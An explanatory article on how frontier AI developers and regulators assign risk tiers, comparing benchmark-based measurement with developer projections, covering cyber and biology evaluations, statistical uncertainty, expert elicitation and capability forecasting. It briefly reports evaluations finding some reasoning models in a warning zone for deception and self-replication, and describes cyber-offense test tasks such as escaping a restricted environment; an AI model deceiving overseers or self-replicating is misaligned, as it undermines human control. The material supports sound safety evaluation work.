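# Benchmark-based and developer-projected risk tiers for frontier AI models

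## What a risk tier is, and two ways of assigning one

A risk tier is a category of risk that a developer or regulator defines in advance to determine which safeguards an AI model needs. Depending on a model's tier, its developer may have to tighten security, hold back a release or stop training. Tiers apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as those performing no more than a year behind the state of the art. AI companies began to publish tiering schemes in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), counted twelve companies with safety policies of this general kind by December 2025, nine of them with explicit capability thresholds.

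The most careful definition of a risk tier comes from *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published after a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It defines tiers as categories of expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In its example, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance, and an 85% chance of something fairly trivial but not a 95% chance. The tiers could run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", with each system placed by its "predicted or measured risk". A measured tier is based on test results alone, while a projected tier is based on a reasoned estimate of a capability or risk that nobody has yet measured.

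In practice, hardly any developers calculate expected harm. Most set the threshold for moving a model into a higher tier by what the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that this makes capability a proxy for risk, since a capability threshold leaves out how likely and how severe the harm would be.

### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes from the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, link what a model can do to the safeguards it requires. A model is "High" if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Only "counterfactual" help counts, meaning help that goes beyond what someone could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise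 the risk, and it must have security controls in place while it develops the model. A model is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it.

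Developers run capability evaluations to find out which side of such a line a model is on. A capability evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do. A benchmark is one kind, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that allow comparison between models. Anthropic's biological evaluation of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a public benchmark, LAB-Bench, along with trials of how much access to the model helped novices and a test of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

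All such results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. A capable model can score badly if testers do this poorly. Caputo and colleagues therefore list among the drawbacks of evaluations that the results are only lower bounds on what a model can do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. A model crosses the "enabling capability" threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without additional safeguards. The developer then judges whether, with the safeguards in place, the model is acceptable to deploy or to train further. Capability evaluations bear directly on the first threshold. The second also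 depends on how well the safeguards work and how resilient society is, so even a perfect benchmark would not settle that judgement.

### What tiers are for

Developers and governments use tiers to secure a model before its training ends, decide whether to release it, inform the public, and trigger legal duties. These uses differ in when someone needs to know the model's tier.

Security measures are needed earliest because a model's weights can be stolen before training is finished. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model operates, and whoever steals them may be able to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Caputo and colleagues therefore want protection against theft in place as soon as development of a high-risk model begins. The developer would base this protection on a preliminary tier, forecast from the planned computing power, data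 and architecture, and can then correct the forecast by testing partly trained versions.

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in late 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The main reasons were the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment (how far it acts in line with human intentions). Amodei did not present this as a tier placement, but the company was setting safeguards to match the expected danger of a model that did not yet exist, and no benchmark could have measured how dangerous that model would be.

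By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, the model can be tested. Preparation for that decision has to start before there is a model to test, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes time. Caputo and colleagues want developers to plan such measures from the early forecast and to test again after applying them. A model still needs a tier after release, because new software around it can give it abilities it lacked when tested, and a newly discovered way around its refusals can make its existing abilities more dangerous.

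The public can use tiers to see how much risk society is accepting from AI and what developers are doing about it. For this purpose, the public can usually wait for test results. It matters much more that "High" at one company means roughly what it means at another.

Legal duties can rest on either measurements or projections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and that a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its training plan, before there is a model to test. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has since proposed that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training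 or internal deployment of a new frontier model. A duty that applies before training can only rest on a projection of the new model, no matter how much its predecessors have been tested.

### Measured or projected, and by whom

Arguments about tiers often run two questions together. One is whether the evidence is measured or projected. The other is whether the developer or an outsider produces it. The answers vary independently:

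| | The developer produces the evidence | An outsider produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | Anthropic runs LAB-Bench on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RAND, a research institute, assesses how far AI adds to biological risk |
| **Projected** | OpenAI's chief scientist forecasts new abilities in models that predict text better | A panel of independent biologists estimates when a model will be able to help a novice make a known pathogen (a hypothetical case) |

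The OpenAI forecast dates from November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, based it on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held back from its training, so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason productively in steps. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.7. The forecast therefore combines past measurements with a projection from them. He also said that OpenAI does not know what the new capabilities will be. That makes the forecast hard to turn into a tier, because a tier like OpenAI's High for biology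 requires a particular ability in a particular field.

Outside forecasts also fit into this scheme. The Frontier Model Forum lists forecasting studies and expert surveys among the methods for working out how AI could lead to disaster. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to estimate what malicious groups could do with a model.

Who assigns a tier and what evidence they use are separate questions, and resolving one does not resolve the other. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous. It would have federal agencies set a common hazard scale, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, and would place independent examiners inside the companies. The examiners would still have to choose between test scores and forecasts, and for an untrained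 model they could only use forecasts. METR notes that the policies of xAI and Magic, two AI developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but a company that runs its own benchmark is still assessing itself.

Some real cases span more than one cell. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in autumn 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Here an outsider made the judgement using the developer's data. Measurement and projection can also overlap. A test score describes a model on one day with one set of tools, so a developer that relies on it for a year of public use is projecting that nothing important will change.

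### Two ways to be wrong

A tier can be too high or too low for a model. If it is too low, the model gets weaker safeguards than its danger warrants, and any resulting harm falls largely on members of the public who did not choose the tier, such as people infected by an engineered pathogen or patients at a hospital shut down by a cyberattack. The developer may face lawsuits or lose its reputation, but it is unlikely to bear more than a fraction of the damage.

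A tier that is too high costs the developer money and slows it down. It also harms users, who wait longer or have legitimate questions refused, and anyone who would have gained from their work. The biological knowledge that worries regulators is closely related to the knowledge that speeds up drug discovery. Amodei called his six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It is hard for outsiders to tell how heavy that burden is in practice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

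So a developer bears the burden of a high tier directly but shares the risks of a low one with everyone else. Caputo and colleagues expect the resulting pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous. An outside assessor would probably favor higher tiers, since officials are blamed for disasters but seldom for approving a medicine late. Moving the decision out of the company would then replace a bias toward low tiers with one toward high tiers.

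Putting a model in too low a tier can also be harder to undo than putting it in too high a tier, because a company can later relax an unnecessary safeguard but cannot recover stolen weights. This is some reason to lean towards the higher tier, though not without limit. Caputo and colleagues propose safety margins for borderline cases that widen as the tiers rise. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of acting before the evidence is in or waiting too long for it, as One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains. Delay also counts as an error, since a model that gets the right tier three months late has spent those months in one that was too low.

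### Four tests of a tiering method

A method of assigning tiers has to do well on validity, consistency, timeliness and resistance to manipulation.

A tier is valid if it tracks the real danger. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the International AI Safety Report on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Projections must also track the real danger, which is harder because the system they describe does not exist yet.

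Consistency means that equally dangerous models land in the same tier, regardless of who built or assessed them. Even a numerical measure can be inconsistent. Pachocki proposed common limits on development, based partly on perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

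A tier is timely if it is ready when the decision is due and stays accurate for as long as anyone relies on it. Timeliness can conflict sharply with validity. The amount of computation in a training run appeals to legislators in large part because it is available very early, but *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the scale of pretraining as its example of a proxy that went wrong.

Resistance to manipulation means that an interested party cannot change the tier without changing the danger. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, advises evaluators to report their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results, which gives outsiders a chance of catching a test that makes a model look safer than it is. Outsiders have less evidence for checking a developer's private plans and forecasts. Tech Trenches makes this point about Anthropic's delay, noting that nobody outside the company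 saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

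## Assigning a tier from benchmark results

To place a model in a measured tier, an evaluator describes how the model could lead to harm and chooses tasks that stand in for that harm. The evaluator then gets the model to do the tasks as well as it can, scores the results and compares the score with a cutoff, the score treated as a sign that the model has crossed a threshold. Every step involves judgement, so two careful evaluators can place the same model in different tiers.

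### From an imagined attack to a score

The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with broad kinds of catastrophe and narrowing them to specific outcomes where a frontier model might help an attacker. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe one such scenario in enough detail to quantify its risk. A cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its systems and installs malware. The group then moves through the network until it has administrator rights, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The risk depends on six quantities: how many groups try this, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each of three stages (getting in, making the malware work, reaching the goal), and the damage from a successful attack.

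Evaluators can't measure those chances by having a model attack a real company, so they need substitute tasks. For the malware stage, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" challenges in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They picked five that involved attack rather than defense, related to writing malware, and ranged from easy to hard. Cybench rates difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. For these five, it ran from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

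Different paths to harm require different tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses Cybench for attacks that a person carries out with a model's help. For attacks that a model carries out alone, it uses 32 simulated environments, built for the report, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness without guidance. On Cybench, the tested models quickly solved problems of low and medium difficulty but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered when a first attempt went wrong. Failing to recover matters much more when no human is involved, because a human partner can notice the error and suggest something else.

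A model's tier also depends on elicitation. Murray and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that ran Cybench on overlapping sets of models. In the study by the benchmark's creators, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes without guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute used its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and all five of its models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. A cutoff at 20 minutes would have put some models in a low tier after the first study and a high tier after the second.

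The evaluator also has to decide what counts as solving a task. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The 83% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked and try again, but 30% is closer to the truth for someone who has one batch of an expensive reagent. Murray and colleagues' experts asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and some of them made different assumptions when answering.

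### When the score is close to the cutoff

Suppose the cutoff for a higher tier is 50% and a model solves 18 of 40 tasks. Its score of 45% would put it in the lower tier. But the 40 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks the evaluator could have used, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error, a measure of how much such scores typically vary, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from about 30% to 60%. The cutoff is well inside that range, so the result doesn't settle the model's tier. Even a model that could solve exactly half of all such tasks would solve 18 or fewer out of 40 almost a third of the time.

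More tasks would narrow the interval, but halving it takes four times as many. An evaluator would need about 380 tasks for a margin of 5 points either way. Running the model many times on the original 40 is cheaper and measures how reliably it solves them, but not how well it would do on others.

So the evaluator needs a rule for unclear results, preferably before seeing any. One option is to use the score alone, which would put this model in the lower tier. Another is to keep a model in the lower tier only if the whole interval is below the cutoff. On a 40-task benchmark, a model could then solve no more than about 13 tasks and stay in the lower tier. This safety margin shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and with 400 tasks, a score of 45% would be just low enough. The stricter rule makes the lower tier harder to reach on a small benchmark, but the developer can pay for a larger one.

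The interval covers only the random error from the choice of tasks. It leaves out errors from poor elicitation, answers that the model saw in training, and differences between the tasks and a real attack. Any of these can produce a bigger error than the 15 points in the example, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce them.

### What the score is compared with

A fixed cutoff is the simplest arrangement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, contains one. In the August 2025 version, a model enters the higher cyber tier if it could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR sets the cutoff at a time horizon of eight hours, meaning that the model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

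Anyone with suitable tasks can apply this rule, and a developer can know the cutoff before training starts. However, the threshold includes cost and the test does not, so a model that solved eight-hour challenges at ten times the price of a human team would pass the test without meeting the threshold. METR also counts the time of a median expert, while Cybench records that of the fastest team in a competition, so an evaluator cannot simply look for Cybench tasks marked "eight hours". METR's tier for AI research has the same eight-hour test for machine learning projects, but a model can also qualify by speeding up researchers more than twofold, which no set of tasks for a model to do alone would measure.

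For biology, METR's example compares a new model with models that have already been classified. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached the company's own biological threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks also belongs in the higher tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise. The comparison works across companies because their thresholds are similar. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that the critical point is "non-expert uplift", meaning help to novices, which also defines OpenAI's High tier.

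This rule doesn't require anyone to specify a dangerous score, which is an advantage because nobody knows what that score is. But the developers had concluded only that they could not rule out their reference models helping a novice make a weapon; none had shown that the models could. A new model with a similar score is therefore classified with the same uncertainty, and three cautious decisions could end up placing dozens of models in a tier. The rule also assumes that both models were tested under similar conditions, which is often untrue when two companies use different harnesses.

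#### Combining danger and safeguards in one number

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, publishes a composite Risk Index for models from leading developers around the world. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: cyber offense, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The index combines benchmarks of what a model can do in an area with benchmarks of how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it. It rises with capability and falls with safety. Over the preceding year, the highest index on record had risen by 31% in cyber offense, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The GPT and Claude families were among the most capable, but their index stayed low throughout because they scored well on safety.

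More recent results point to a much steeper rise. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In May, it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI moved to version 2.0 of its monitoring platform in July, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are comparable only if the older models were also scored on the new version.

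A single number makes it easy to rank models and follow trends, but very different dangers can get the same score. A hypothetical index, simpler than any real one, might multiply capability by the share of harmful requests that get through. A model with a capability of 90 that lets through 20% would score 18, and so would a model with a capability of 30 that lets through 60%. If someone steals both models' weights and removes the safeguards, the first is three times as dangerous as the second. Such an index is therefore reasonable for judging the risk from ordinary public access but poor for deciding how well a developer should protect the weights.

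#### Warning lines before the forbidden one

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, developed a scheme that uses red and yellow lines to divide models into three zones. A red line is an outcome that society should not tolerate, and a yellow line is an early warning, such as a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer suspends development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

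Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the first edition of the report by Liu and colleagues, applied these zones to 18 models in July 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offense or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were also yellow for self-replication or deception. For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most models were yellow, and it wanted more detailed study of the threats before claiming more.

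The February 2026 edition covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It updates five of the original seven areas and leaves out biology and chemistry, where the earlier result was least certain. Liu and colleagues found that the newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than the previous generation. Their overview of the tests no longer has a column for zones, so it is harder to tell what the increase in persuasiveness means for any model's safeguards.

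Using three zones makes borderline scores easier to handle, because a model that solves 18 of 40 tasks can be placed in the yellow zone instead of being classed as either safe or forbidden. This creates two uncertain boundaries instead of one, but a mistake at either is less serious. Red lines are still hard to test for because they are outcomes. Whether a model could bring one about depends on its capabilities, who uses it, and in what setting, and a benchmark measures only the capabilities.

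Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, that the deployment setting can be decisive for models whose weights anyone can download. They keep the same yellow and red lines but ask developers to set the test results that trigger action more conservatively for these models, because the developer cannot monitor their use or recall them, and users can train the safeguards away. On this view, a score that is acceptable for a model behind a company's own interface may be too high for an open-weight model. It also follows that a composite index should give less credit for safeguards on an open-weight model than on a closed one.

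### From a score to an estimate of harm

All of these cutoffs depend on a belief about how much harm a given score implies. Murray and colleagues tried to make that belief explicit. In a two-hour online workshop, they told cybersecurity experts that professional forecasters had estimated a cybercrime group's chance of getting its malware to work without a language model at 25%. For each of the five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated what the chance would be if that task was the hardest one the group's model could solve. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with the other experts in their group, and revised it.

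The organizers removed the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The others thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The width of that last range comes largely from a disagreement between the workshop's two groups. Averaging their individual final estimates for four of the tasks gives the following picture:

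| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Find a memory error in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Get around limits on what a user can type in | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Break out of a restricted Python environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Groups A and B had the same information about what the model could do. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work involves messy, connected problems rather than self-contained puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

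This disagreement is big enough to change a model's tier. In the six-part scenario, expected yearly damage is the product of the number of groups, their attempts per year, the three chances of success, and the damage per attack. With the other factors fixed, raising the malware chance from 25% to 33% increases expected damage by about a third, while raising it to 58% more than doubles it. If a doubling of expected damage moved a model to a higher tier, the model would move up on Group A's estimate but not on Group B's. Even a perfectly accurate benchmark would not resolve this disagreement. Murray and colleagues similarly conclude that building more puzzles of this kind will not help and that researchers should look for tests closer to the harm itself.

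The table also gives some reason to doubt that difficulty is a good measure of danger. Group A's average dropped slightly between the second and third tasks, although the third took the fastest humans three times as long. The group was one person smaller by then, which accounts for part of the drop. A cutoff in hours or minutes assumes that longer tasks are more dangerous, but one of the group's experts considered the third task more tedious than creative, and less relevant to malware.

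The estimates are not robust. For the harder tasks, they come from five people, three in one group and two in the other, who had 15 minutes per task. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time simply because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Agreement within each group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the members had just talked to each other. On the first task, Group A's estimates ranged from 27% to 35% before the discussion and from 28% to 29% after it.

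*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) describes a more thorough version of the procedure. Experts estimate each quantity in a risk scenario at five levels of model capability, with a confidence interval, in two rounds spread over a longer period. A scenario can contain tens of quantities, and with 30, each expert would have to make 150 estimates per round. The extra time should remove misunderstandings like those in the workshop, but the experts would still lack what they most need, a record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

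### Do cyber benchmarks measure the wrong thing?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two Cisco cybersecurity researchers who took part in that workshop, raise a more basic objection in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They apply the point that capability is only a proxy for risk to cyber benchmarks. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and partly indicates how often it will happen, but doesn't measure how bad it would be. Whether attackers will use the capability depends on other things, such as whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection.

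Their best example is phishing. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails very cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group that tracks phishing saw attacks drop suddenly that spring, and attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If that explanation is right, scammers were limited by the supply of web addresses, and a benchmark of email writing would have measured something they already had enough of.

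Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, phrased so that the purpose was not obvious, and tested them on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied at least 90% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude answered just over half of the questions correctly, and Gemini answered a third correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because a chatbot of this kind speeds up techniques that attackers already know but does not let them attack many more targets at once. A complete beginner would also not know what to ask.

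They raise one counterargument themselves: nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testing widely would give early warning even if most of the abilities never matter. They accept that their list of factors is incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. For assigning tiers, the counterargument seems stronger than they allow, because a developer that waits for evidence of real attacks before raising a model's tier will raise it only after the attacks have done damage.

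Their verdict of moderate risk was also about the chatbots of 2024. They expected more danger from systems that could automate whole stages of an attack, because these would save labor and let attackers work at scale. Models have moved in that direction. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began in 2025 to complete cyber tasks that typically require over ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only tasks for people with less than one. The objection to inferring risk directly from a score still holds. It applies to modest scores as well as high ones, since a model with a modest score could still pose a serious danger if the one thing it did well was what attackers had lacked.

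### A direct test in biology

In biology, researchers have used a randomized trial to measure how benchmark scores translate into harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to have either help from language models or only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

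At about the same time, models were doing very well on written tests of laboratory skill. In Concordia AI's results for 2025, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini from that April, beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols. UK AISI also reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Yet the novices with language models did not do clearly better on the trial's main measure, contrary to what one would have expected from such scores.

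The models may still have helped. The 153 participants were split almost evenly, and the two percentages represent four people who finished in the language-model group and five in the internet-only group. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly double the internet-only rate. The tasks were so hard for novices that the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

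The researchers also compared results task by task, and the people with language models did better on four out of five tasks. Pooling these results, they estimated that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter, or increased it more than two and a half times, which would worry a biosecurity official. The researchers made this estimate after seeing the main result, which is a further reason for caution.

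METR's example framework allowed this kind of evidence to override high biology scores. But the trial would only weakly support a developer's argument for a lower tier. The higher tier is for models that significantly increase a non-expert's chance of success, and the trial's interval, which reaches 2.62, does not exclude such an increase.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. Participants used language models from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes or explaining hands-on steps. People may also have become better at using them. But a higher benchmark score is not enough to show that a new model helps more, because the models in the trial came from a generation that already had high scores. Only another trial could measure the difference, and this one was run in the summer of 2025 but not published until February 2026. A developer that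 has to choose safeguards for a new model before results from another trial are available will have to estimate how much the model would help a novice.

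## Assigning a tier from a developer's projections

Developers make four kinds of projection. They estimate the chance that a model poses a danger it hasn't been tested for. Before training a model, they predict what it will be able to do, so that they can protect it in time. After testing a model, they estimate how much more it will be able to do as people build new tools around it. They also estimate when a model in a series will reach the next tier.

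Some of these projections are much easier to check than others. A developer can check a prediction made before training by testing the finished model a few months later, and a predicted date when that date arrives. Gains after release are harder to track because outsiders discover many of them. An estimate that a danger has a 10% chance of being present is even harder to check, since it could have been reasonable whether or not the danger turns out to be there.

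### Predicting a model before training it

Predictions made before training usually start from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's size and training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a well-known version:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

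Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because no model can predict every next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. A developer trains a series of small models, fits *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β to their losses, and then puts in the size and data planned for the large model. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the extra loss from limited size. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the developer can also work out which combination of size and data would reach a given loss with the least computation.

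Loss is fairly predictable because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with viruses or malware. A tier depends on particular skills, and a skill can appear suddenly even when the abilities behind it improve smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 20 independent steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the attack about 1% of the time. That rises to about 36% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and to about 82% at 99%.

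Some sudden jumps are partly a result of the metric used. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and others showing that a jump on one metric can be a smooth rise on another. In the 20-step attack, a forecaster who knew the steps and scored each one separately would see steady progress, which would make forecasting easier. But the attacker still needs all 20 steps, so the danger would arrive suddenly. Pimpale and colleagues also cite a study by Owen, who found that training compute predicted average performance across a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones. This is a problem for tiers because a threshold such as helping a novice make a known pathogen is much closer to an individual task than to an average.

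Caputo and colleagues consider scaling laws good enough for a preliminary tier, but they say final capability is harder to predict for two kinds of model: those specialized for a field such as biological research, and reasoning models, whose performance depends on the computing used in answering as well as in training. Most frontier models are now reasoning models, so the second case is less of an exception than it was when they wrote in June 2025.

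### From a release date to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast something closer to a dangerous skill, the scores of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps). Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, so the forecast starts from release dates alone. It has two stages:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer.
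2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. The curve flattens at both ends because a score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models before choosing this one. They repeatedly fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on frontier models, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. Another method had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but it needed a full set of benchmark results for each model. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are a poor guide to the method's accuracy a year ahead.

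The forecasts, published in February 2025, were for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the 87% forecast. That is within the typical error from the comparison of methods, a respectable result for a method that uses no information about a model except its release date. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were fitted mostly to models from before the spread of reasoning, but on this benchmark the forecast was slightly too high.

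The forecasts of dates were much less precise. The central estimate for when a model would match human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. For a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate was March 2026 with the best harnesses and January 2028 with a simple one. A developer can plan around a possible ten-point error in a score, but an eight-year range is little help in deciding when safeguards must be ready.

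### Dating the next threshold

Time horizons are better suited to forecasting dates because they have no equivalent of a 100% score, although the tasks used to measure them can still run out. METR introduced the measure in work by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on most of 170 software and research tasks, which took between one second and 30 hours, and estimated the times for the rest. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

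*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

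Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). They were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon without changing the trend much.

To turn a trend into a date, a developer multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings needed, which is log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ current horizon). If its best model has a two-hour horizon and the next tier starts at eight hours, as in METR's example framework, the horizon must double twice. That would take 6 months if horizons double every three months, 8 months if they double every four, and 14 months if they double every seven. Frontier models have already passed that threshold, but developers behind the frontier still have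 to make the calculation.

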